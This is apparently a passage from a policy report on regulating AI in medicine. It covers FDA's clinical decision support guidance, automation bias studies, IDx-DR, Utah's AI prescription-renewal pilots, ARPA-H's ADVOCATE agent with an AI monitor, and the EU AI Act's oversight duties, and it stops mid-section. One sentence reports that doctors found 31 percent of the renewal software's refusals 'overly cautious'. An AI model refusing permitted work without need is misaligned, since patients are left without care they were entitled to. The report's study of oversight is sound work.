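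The groups met some of the same problems as NHTSA, including how to put a car into a test mode and which requirements should refer to passengers once there is no driver. NHTSA has proposed its changes standard by standard over many months, whereas the UN forum handled the whole review as one package with one deadline. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) records that in November 2025 the French delegate, speaking for the groups' chairs, warned that they might miss the deadline and suggested spreading the amendments over two sessions. The forum kept the June deadline. Its working party on crash protection then agreed 18 sets of amendments in a four-day meeting in December, on subjects such as seat belts, steering mechanisms and frontal collisions.

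Amending all the rules together is practical because a vehicle has to meet them all at once and gains little from a partial set of changes. The speed may also have a drawback, since eighteen amendments in four days leaves little time for discussion in the room, although specialists had prepared the texts beforehand. If the groups missed an assumption or worded an exception badly, manufacturers will probably discover it when they try to get an unusual vehicle approved.

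The groups still had to settle rules on electromagnetic interference, crash protection for one new class of vehicle, and the lamps that show other road users when software is driving. They also concluded that city shuttles and delivery robots may eventually need their own vehicle category.

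## American medical software that a clinician is expected to check

American law on medical software deliberately relies on a human, whereas the road traffic conventions simply assumed there would be a driver. In 2016 Congress exempted some software from regulation on the condition that a clinician can check its advice. Whether a program faces a safety review can therefore depend on what its developer expects a doctor to do with it.

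### When software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, covers any machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Because the definition depends on intended purpose, software can be a device even if it runs on an ordinary laptop, and a general chatbot may not be one even if doctors ask it about their patients.

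According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), every device manufacturer has basic duties such as registering and reporting adverse events. Most AI devices also need FDA clearance before sale. The manufacturer usually obtains it by showing that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology.

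The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition. Some of these exclusions do not involve a clinician at all. A program that schedules appointments for a hospital or determines whether a patient is eligible for benefits is not a device, even if nobody reviews its output. The exclusion for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians decide about individual patients, is narrower. Under the U.S. Code, such software must meet four criteria:

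1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on it.

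The last two criteria, here called the recommendation criterion and the review criterion, both depend on a person. The review criterion concerns what the developer intends and what the software makes possible. A clinician must be able to find out why the software suggests a particular drug, but the criterion does not require that clinicians actually look.

Congress let the health secretary reverse an exclusion after finding that a program is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must publish the evidence and take comments for at least 30 days before regulating the program as a device.

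### The guidance of 2022 and 2026

Congress did not define "recommendation" or specify how much a clinician must be able to see. FDA filled these gaps with nonbinding guidance, which developers use to judge whether they need the agency's permission. It published a draft in September 2019 and the final version, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in 2022.

In 2022 the FDA read the recommendation criterion narrowly. Software met it by offering a list of options, ranked or unranked. Software did not meet the criterion if it gave "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", which in the FDA's reading included a risk score for a particular disease, or if it was for time-critical decisions.

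FDA's reason was automation bias, people's tendency to "over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". A clinician may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because no alert appeared. FDA argued that a user is "more likely to accept a single output as correct" without considering other information, and that urgency increases the risk by leaving no time to do so. It cited only one source for the argument about single outputs, a 2004 aerospace conference paper.

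The replacement, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), came out on 6 January and was reissued with a small correction on 29 January. FDA still holds that a specific output fails the recommendation criterion. But where "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, which means the software is still legally a device but FDA chooses not to apply the device rules to it. This is less secure for a developer than the exclusion, because FDA could reverse its policy without a change in the statute.

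FDA removed urgency from the recommendation criterion, but urgent software still fails the review criterion because a clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the advice. The correction of 29 January deleted a leftover reference to urgency in the recommendation criterion that National Law Review had noticed. In FDA's examples, the agency will not enforce the rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but it will if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

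In 2026 FDA kept its definition of automation bias but moved it to the discussion of the review criterion and dropped the argument about single outputs. It also relaxed what developers should disclose. In 2022 it asked them to summarize the "logic or methods" behind the recommendations, but a summary of the "general approach" may now be enough, in as much detail as suits the user.

### One tool in three versions

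Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that reads the symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics in the records of pneumonia patients who are not in immediate danger. The program can present its results in three ways.

| Version | What the doctor does | Status under the 2022 guidance | Status under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists suitable antibiotics, with the guideline and patient facts behind each | Chooses one | Not a device | Not a device |
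| Names one antibiotic, with the same explanation | Accepts, changes or rejects it | Device | Device, but FDA does not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Orders the antibiotic itself | Nothing before the order | Device | Device |

The list passes because the doctor can choose among several options and see the reasons for them. The program would become a device if it also analysed the chest X-ray, which fails the first criterion, or if it were for patients in septic shock, whose doctors have no time to review the list.

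The program that names one antibiotic closely resembles an example FDA gave in 2026. If another antibiotic would do equally well, naming only one now makes the program a device that FDA intends to regulate. As National Law Review pointed out, FDA did not explain how it will decide that only one option is appropriate. This is awkward because the doctor often has to check whether other options are suitable. If the program has missed an allergy, its single option is wrong, and the condition for leniency does not hold for that patient.

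The ordering agent fails both criteria that involve a person, because it gives no recommendation to a professional and nobody reviews the basis of the order before it takes effect. The company would need FDA authorisation, which the makers of a few systems that diagnose without a clinician have obtained. Combining the agent with the list in one product would not remove this requirement. Under the Cures Act, FDA cannot regulate the listing function as a device, but it may consider the list's effect on the ordering function when it evaluates that function.

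Congress made the clinician's involvement a condition of the exclusion, so software that acts alone is subject to the ordinary device rules. This is better than American vehicle law, where removing the driver left nobody responsible for testing how well the software drives.

A program that fills in an antibiotic order and waits for a doctor's signature is a harder case than one that only names the drug or one that orders it. FDA's guidance does not address this design directly, but several examples it treats leniently involve a draft that a clinician should have "reviewed, revised, and finalized". The software would have the same legal status whether the doctor studies the draft or signs thirty in a row.

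### Whether clinicians check in practice

Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

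Some of that gap reflects the help from correct suggestions, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones. Experience also seems to protect readers more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. When the markings were false, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

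Software that analyses images is a device anyway, so these results matter mainly as evidence about people. Text advice is closer to what Congress excluded from the device definition. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70 percent consulted it. Physicians whose version contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the rest, so the training evidently did not teach them to catch the errors.

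None of these studies tested the review criterion itself, which assumes that a clinician who can see the basis of a recommendation can judge it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came close to doing so. In that study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

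The AI's advice raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. After seeing it, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 such cases where they found no source supporting the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported it.

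The physicians in the second group had looked at the basis, as the review criterion envisages, and it had persuaded them of something false. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, had a similar result. Systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

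### Lists, single answers and time pressure

Later evidence has not supported FDA's 2022 belief that a list of options is safer than a single answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to choose fluids and drugs to support circulation. Some saw one recommended treatment, others two or three options to consider, and others a few options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had scored every possible choice beforehand.

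A physician who always followed the AI's single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment in only 31.8 percent of these cases. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.9 percent for those who saw options to consider, 42.9 percent for those who saw options to avoid, and 47.1 percent for those with no AI. Only the gap between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant, so the experiment does not prove that one answer is better than a list, but it gives no sign that one answer is worse, as FDA had assumed it would be.

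Physicians given a single recommendation often moved to a neighbouring treatment when the advice was bad. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple answer left them free to think about the patient. Physicians given several options chose a listed treatment more often than unaided physicians did, 38.5 percent of the time compared with 15.6 percent, and showed little ability to tell good lists from bad. One complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

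FDA's stricter treatment of urgent software seems justified whether or not urgency increases bias, because a doctor with no time to read the basis for a recommendation cannot review it. The evidence on bias is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct initial assessment in 7 percent of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it appeared to make the resulting errors more severe.

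The experiments suggest that clinicians check AI advice some of the time and catch many errors, but not reliably. They could do worse in real use. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, 30 percent of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, which gives an attentive reader a reason to be suspicious. If a good program errs once in 200 recommendations and a doctor sees 20 a day, the doctor meets one error about every ten working days, after nearly 200 correct answers. It is hard to stay alert for errors that rare, as it is for drivers supervising a car that almost never misses a stop sign.

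It is also unclear how much the clinician's check adds. *AI Consilium* cites two randomised trials in which physicians with a language model did better than physicians without one, but did not clearly beat the model alone. If that result holds in hospitals, the clinician's review is a weaker safeguard than Congress supposed. It would also mean the software is fairly good, which makes the weakness less dangerous.

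### The case for a light touch

FDA presented the 2026 guidance as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Danzis and Dworkin, *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software*, 2026). It also attributed some of the changes to a need to "adapt to the times", according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

The agency was also responding to its critics. McCarty (2026) wrote in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the 2022 version had "set a dismal record for pushback". According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, accused FDA of adding conditions that were not in the statute and so holding back new tools. They had a point, because the exclusion Congress wrote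 refers to "recommendations" and mentions neither lists nor urgency.

There are also practical reasons. A doctor, who is licensed and liable for the result, may follow a textbook or a colleague's single suggestion without federal review. The 2022 reading also gave companies a reason to add a second, weaker option to the screen, which could keep a program outside regulation but would not make anyone think harder. And delay does harm when a tool corrects nearly five wrong answers for each right one it makes wrong, as Chanda and colleagues' system did.

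Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to agree on a plan with the FDA for future changes and then make those changes without a new application. This weakens the argument that frequent updates make software unsuitable for device regulation.

These reasons justify the change on single recommendations, and the sepsis experiment also supports it, but they do not show that a clinician's review can be taken for granted. Developers benefit from light regulation partly because the law treats the doctor as the safeguard, and the studies give them little reason to assume that the doctor will always act as one.

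### Assistive on paper, decisive in use

A program can therefore meet all four criteria while doctors follow nearly everything it recommends. The law treats it as an aid even though, in practice, it makes the decisions. The statute depends on the developer's intention, much as SAE's driving levels do, and a sincere developer can be wrong about how busy people will behave. If a patient is harmed, the doctor who signed is the obvious person to blame, even if the hospital's schedule left only a minute for each case.

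FDA is poorly placed to notice problems with software excluded from device regulation. The duty to report adverse events covers devices, so developers of excluded programs don't have to report them to the agency. The health secretary can bring a program back under regulation only with evidence of likely harm, which the exclusion makes harder to collect. Generative AI widens this gap. As of June 2026, FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on it, so doctors who took advice from such models were probably using software that the agency had never reviewed.

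In principle, a developer could run a better test by putting known errors into a trial version and measuring how often clinicians keep their own correct answer, as Chanda and colleagues did. FDA already notes that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether they meet the review criterion. It could ask for such testing routinely in its guidance, without waiting for Congress. But the critics of 2022 would probably object again that the statute requires only an opportunity to review. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

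FDA changed its interpretation a little over three years after publishing it, far faster than the vehicle regulator changed its brake rule, so the history does not look like lock-in. But FDA changed the part that companies complained about. Nobody with comparable influence had a reason to complain that doctors might not be checking the software, and the patients affected would rarely know.

When Congress passed FDA's 2026 budget, it gave the agency 90 days to report whether it needs new powers to monitor the performance of AI-enabled devices after they go on sale. Such powers would not cover excluded software, because it is not a device.

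## American approval of medical systems that diagnose or prescribe alone

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease. It was the first system in any field of medicine that the FDA had authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician. Device law did not prevent this, because it requires a manufacturer to show that its product is safe and effective for a stated purpose but does not specify who must do the work. American law has had more trouble with agents whose purpose is hard to state and with agents that prescribe drugs, a job that other laws reserve for licensed people.

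### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. According to *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, people with poorly controlled diabetes should have an eye check at least once a year, but only half do, partly because they have to visit a specialist. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and within minutes the software reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without a clinician reading the photographs.

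The study behind the FDA's decision, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics, none of whom had a history of diabetic retinopathy. The staff who operated the system first took a standard training course. To establish the correct diagnoses, certified photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. A patient counted as positive if either eye had more than mild disease.

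The reading centre found 198 such patients. IDx-DR identified 87.2 percent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the others (its specificity). It obtained usable images from 96.1 percent of patients. Before the trial, the investigators had set targets of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true sensitivity could be a little below the target.

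Among 1,000 similar patients, about 240 would have the disease. The system would catch about 210 of them, miss about 30, and send about 70 people to a specialist unnecessarily. If only half of the 1,000 would otherwise have had an eye check, about 120 cases would have gone undetected even if the specialists made no mistakes.

The task also suited a machine because its question has a yes-or-no answer that experts can check, and because mistakes are usually recoverable. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary appointment, and a missed case may be caught at the next yearly test, since the disease tends to progress slowly.

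Even so, the system's accuracy depends on how experts separate mild from serious disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch test in which three retinal specialists graded the images on two scales. The software's sensitivity was 91 percent on one scale and 68 percent on the other.

The FDA authorised the software for use with a particular Topcon camera. It limited the test to adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with the eye disease, and excluded people who were pregnant or had symptoms such as blurred vision. The system identifies people who need to see a specialist, who then makes the final diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which the article calls exceptional. This avoids a moral crumple zone, in which clinic staff would be blamed for the software's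 errors even though they could not have judged the photographs themselves.

### The De Novo route

Most AI devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier product, but IDx-DR had no such predecessor. By default, the law puts a new type of device in the highest of three risk classes, which requires the most demanding review. Under the De Novo procedure, the manufacturer of a novel device with low or moderate risk can ask FDA to put it in a lower class. FDA then sets conditions for that type of device, such as clinical testing and operator training, and later manufacturers can seek to show that their products are substantially equivalent to the first one.

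EyeArt, a rival eye-screening system, received FDA clearance in 2020. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* gives its sensitivity as 96 percent and its specificity as 88 percent, but these figures come from a different trial than IDx-DR's, so they do not show that EyeArt is better.

De Novo lets FDA write rules for a new kind of device once someone has built one and can supply evidence about it. FDA authorized IDx-DR this way without a new statute or a theory of autonomy. By contrast, NHTSA had to start a separate rulemaking before a car without a brake pedal could comply with its standards. De Novo may still steer developers somewhat, because a company will find it easier to build another camera-based eye test than a product with no predecessor.

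### Approving changes in advance

FDA traditionally evaluates a device as submitted and expects it to stay much the same. A manufacturer that makes a significant change usually has to apply again, which is awkward for software that its developers keep improving. To address this, a manufacturer can now include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. FDA proposed these plans in 2019, Congress wrote them into the statute in 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI devices in August 2025.

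Suppose the maker of an eye test wants its software to support a second camera. In its plan, the company could commit to comparing the software's results on images from that camera with a reading centre's grades, and to releasing the update only if sensitivity stays above 85 percent. Once FDA accepts the plan, the company can run the test and release the update without a new application. It would have to apply again to add glaucoma detection, because that is a different purpose.

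This is better than requiring permission each time, as California does for seven kinds of change to a driverless car. But the manufacturer has to know in advance what will change. Retraining a general-purpose language model may alter its answers to thousands of kinds of question, and nobody could list them beforehand.

### An agent with no single purpose

The FDA's whole review of a device depends on its "intended use", a statement of what the device does and for whom. The intended use of IDx-DR determined which patients the investigators recruited, what counted as a right answer and how many errors were acceptable. A general medical agent might both discuss a rash and adjust a heart drug, and each task would need its own study patients and standard of correctness.

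Running a separate trial for each of the hundreds of conditions a family doctor sees would be impractical because of the number of patients alone. The IDx-DR trial needed 900 people to find 198 cases of a condition that is common among diabetics. Finding as many cases of a condition that affects one patient in 100 would take about 20,000 people.

The rule also gives developers a reason to be vague about what their software does. A company that claims its software detects one disease has to prove it, while a general chatbot may avoid review altogether, even though patients may rely on the chatbot for more serious decisions.

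The Congressional Research Service notes a proposal to regulate generative AI more like a health care provider than a device. A doctor's licence, like generative AI, is not tied to a specific intended use. The state tests a sample of what a doctor knows, requires years of supervised work, and can discipline the doctor afterwards. Licensing law is therefore better suited to open-ended work than device law, but legislators wrote it for humans.

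### Who may prescribe

The federal government regulates medical products, and the states license the people who practise medicine. IDx-DR fell under federal regulation alone because it only advises the clinic to refer a patient. Prescribing falls under both federal and state law. The federal drug statute allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law", and the states decide who that is. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asked whether existing definitions of "prescriber" and "practitioner" exclude AI unless a legislature provides otherwise.

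These laws assume a human prescriber, as the road conventions assumed a driver. But legislators restricted prescribing to people with medical training for reasons that still apply when software does it.

### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health chatbot, and the service opened in January 2026. Adults can renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written for $4. The service covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances.

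A patient proves who they are and sends a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed medicines, and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

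The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces human checks in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves each prescription renewal before the pharmacy receives it. This phase originally covered 250 patients in total, but the state changed this to 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs. The office must approve the move to the second phase, in which a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. In the third, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

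Utah had to waive several rules to let the software renew prescriptions. The state's licensing division agreed not to treat these renewals as unlawful practice, and not to discipline a doctor who serves only as the "named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy nonetheless tells the public in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that "the licensing standards that apply to them are untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the agreement.

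Every renewal still carries a licensed doctor's name, and the agreement leaves patients free to sue. A doctor who never saw a request could therefore escape professional discipline for it but still face a malpractice claim. Insurance should reduce the doctor's financial risk, since the office requires companies to carry malpractice insurance for AI errors or to insure themselves.

Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for the pilot. The office now bars companies in the scheme from using broad disclaimers of this kind.

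### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months of the pilot, when doctors were still approving every renewal. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the rest, that doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases. Doctors considered 31 percent of the software's decisions not to renew "overly cautious."

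Doctronic has publicly cited 97 percent agreement with human doctors. But a case counts as agreement if either doctor approves, so a second opinion can only raise the figure. The first doctor was not yet ready to approve about one in eleven of the renewals the software recommended.

The reviewers also worked from the information that the software had gathered. For example, a patient who has taken the blood pressure drug lisinopril for five years may have a recent blood test that shows failing kidneys, which clear the drug from the body. A record of dispensed medicines does not include that test, and the patient may not know the result. The software would recommend renewal, and a doctor who saw the same information would probably agree, so the case would count as evidence of accuracy. The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by comparing the software with an independent reading centre that had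 better images.

Utah's officials knew about the missing records, and in the May memorandum they accepted that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness. They recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, while letting them decline both. They argued that ordinary renewals are often no better informed, because a busy clinician may approve a queue of requests with little review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. By some estimates, as many as 22 percent of Utah adults have no regular doctor, and a strict rule would have excluded many of them.

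This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the software with an ideal doctor, but it would be more convincing if the pilot measured what happens to comparable patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way. The benchmarks in the agreement instead include approval rates, how often the software agrees with doctors, and customer satisfaction.

The trial is also small. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 renewal requests between January and September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). If the threshold of 250 counts only those renewals, at most two groups of drugs could have reached it by then. A sample of 250 is enough to reveal common mistakes, but if one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 78 percent chance that the sample included no such case. About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of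 serious safety incidents, which is reassuring but does not rule out harm at that rate.

### The objections of doctors and patient advocates

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April it asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, arguing that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgment and that patients who renew without one may stay on unsuitable drugs for years. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). Officials have since formed a working group with the board. They also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

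The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, opposes any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe. It argues that a system's agreement with reviewing doctors is not enough to show safety. The consumer group Public Citizen supported the call for suspension and warned that review by a doctor can become "rubber-stamp approval" when doctors have many cases and little time.

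These criticisms conflict slightly. If doctors approve whatever the software recommends, requiring a doctor's signature on every renewal protects patients less than the physicians' organizations assume. Public Citizen proposes making companies document when clinicians reject the software's output, which would at least show whether clinicians are really checking it. The demand for independent evidence seems stronger than the demand for a signature, and the state has partly accepted it by starting an independent review of the pilot's data.

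Doctors also have an interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, and Pierson's account of politics suggests that they will resist change, but that does not make them wrong. By Liebowitz and Margolis's definition, the licensing rule would be locked in only if a better rule were already known, and Utah's data are too limited to establish one.

### What a state cannot waive

Utah has also allowed AI to issue initial prescriptions, not just renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a year-long pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams to adults who have not used them before. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions every day. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The software can choose only from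 an approved list of treatments, and it does not handle severe acne.

The law professor Sara Gerke told the magazine that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the Nolla system is a medical device that needs FDA review. It appears to be a device under the federal definition, because the software analyses photographs of patients' faces and the exclusion for decision support does not cover the analysis of medical images. Doctronic's software would also fall outside the exclusion once it renews prescriptions without a clinician's review.

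Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked FDA for permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. FDA may reasonably let a small state trial run, but if it continues not to intervene, a company could reach patients more easily by calling its software a practitioner than by proving that it works as a device, as IDx-DR's maker had to do in a 900-person trial.

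Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescribing practitioner if the state authorises it and FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. Requiring both permissions is sensible, because each level of government would judge what it knows about. A 2023 version died in committee, and the current bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, proposed in September 2025, would allow AI developers temporary waivers of federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

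### The federal project to build a prescribing agent

The federal government is also funding an AI agent that would go through FDA review. ARPA-H, a health research agency, launched the ADVOCATE programme in January 2026 to build an agent that manages heart disease between appointments. Its planned tasks include writing and modifying prescriptions (American Hospital Association, 2026). Nearly half of American counties have no cardiologist, so many patients wait a long time for changes to their drugs.

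ARPA-H has chosen three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, to develop competing agents, and has committed up to $33.7 million in the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme. Updoc's language model talks to the patient and proposes actions, but a set of rules written by clinicians must validate each one. Stanford University is building an AI system that would monitor the agents after deployment and flag unsafe advice, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

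The programme began with heart failure because of the law. Its manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, said that "you need an intended use for your technology", BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care* (2026) reports. This old requirement has made the agent narrower than its technology would allow, which is probably an advantage for a first attempt because investigators can define who has heart failure and which doses are right, and measure how often patients end up in hospital.

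The monitoring system departs further from FDA's usual practice, because one AI system would continuously monitor another, whereas FDA has generally relied on manufacturers and users to report problems. This could catch errors that a tired doctor would miss, but a monitor built on similar technology may miss the same errors as the agent. The Johns Hopkins evaluators will need to test it with deliberate errors, as researchers have done with clinicians.

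The companies must submit their applications to FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts, by 2028. Another patient-facing product, a generative AI application from RecovryAI, may reach that stage sooner, having received FDA's "breakthrough" designation in March 2026. The blog hrimtech describes it as a chatbot that checks on patients twice a day for 30 days after a joint replacement and refers concerns to their care team. The designation brings closer contact with FDA and faster review, but does not allow the company to sell the product. If FDA authorises it through De Novo, later patient-facing agents could cite it as their predecessor.

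FDA authorisation would not make a heart agent a licensed practitioner. ADVOCATE's developers could put a doctor's name on each prescription, as Utah does, but the doctor would then be answerable for the agent's decisions. Otherwise, they would need state legislatures or Congress to change the law on prescribing. The programme's contracts give developers two years to prepare for FDA review but do not exempt them from the fifty state licensing systems.

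## The European Union's AI Act and its duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, applies its strict rules to systems based on their purpose, and one of those rules requires human oversight. American law, by contrast, can exempt a medical program from device regulation because a clinician is able to check its advice. The AI Act covers AI agents without naming them. It leaves technical standards to specify how a person should oversee an agent that takes thousands of actions, and those standards are late.

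### Which systems count as high-risk

Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so it includes both a program that ranks job applicants and an agent that ranks them, writes to them and books their interviews.

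A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an independent body must check under other EU law, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include education, credit, policing and employment. The list includes filtering job applications but not summarising meeting notes. The main duty for an agent that only summarises notes is to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI.

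Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, ensure that it keeps logs, and assess whether it complies with the Act before putting it on the market. The deployer, such as an employer that uses the system, must monitor it and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties, so three companies may share responsibility for one recruitment agent.

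Adding a human reviewer does not change an AI system's risk classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain that classification depends only on the system's intended purpose. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as converting the file formats of applications, but not "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. A tool that gives recruiters a list of the top five candidates is high-risk even if the recruiters may ignore the list.

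The draft also closes two loopholes that matter for agents. A company cannot avoid the rules by splitting an agent into modules that look harmless on their own, because the European Commission would assess linked actions together if they serve a high-risk purpose. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, whereas under American device law a provider can benefit from being vague about intended use.

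An employer can also become a provider without intending to. If it buys a general office agent that is not high-risk and turns it into a tool for ranking applicants, it takes on the provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

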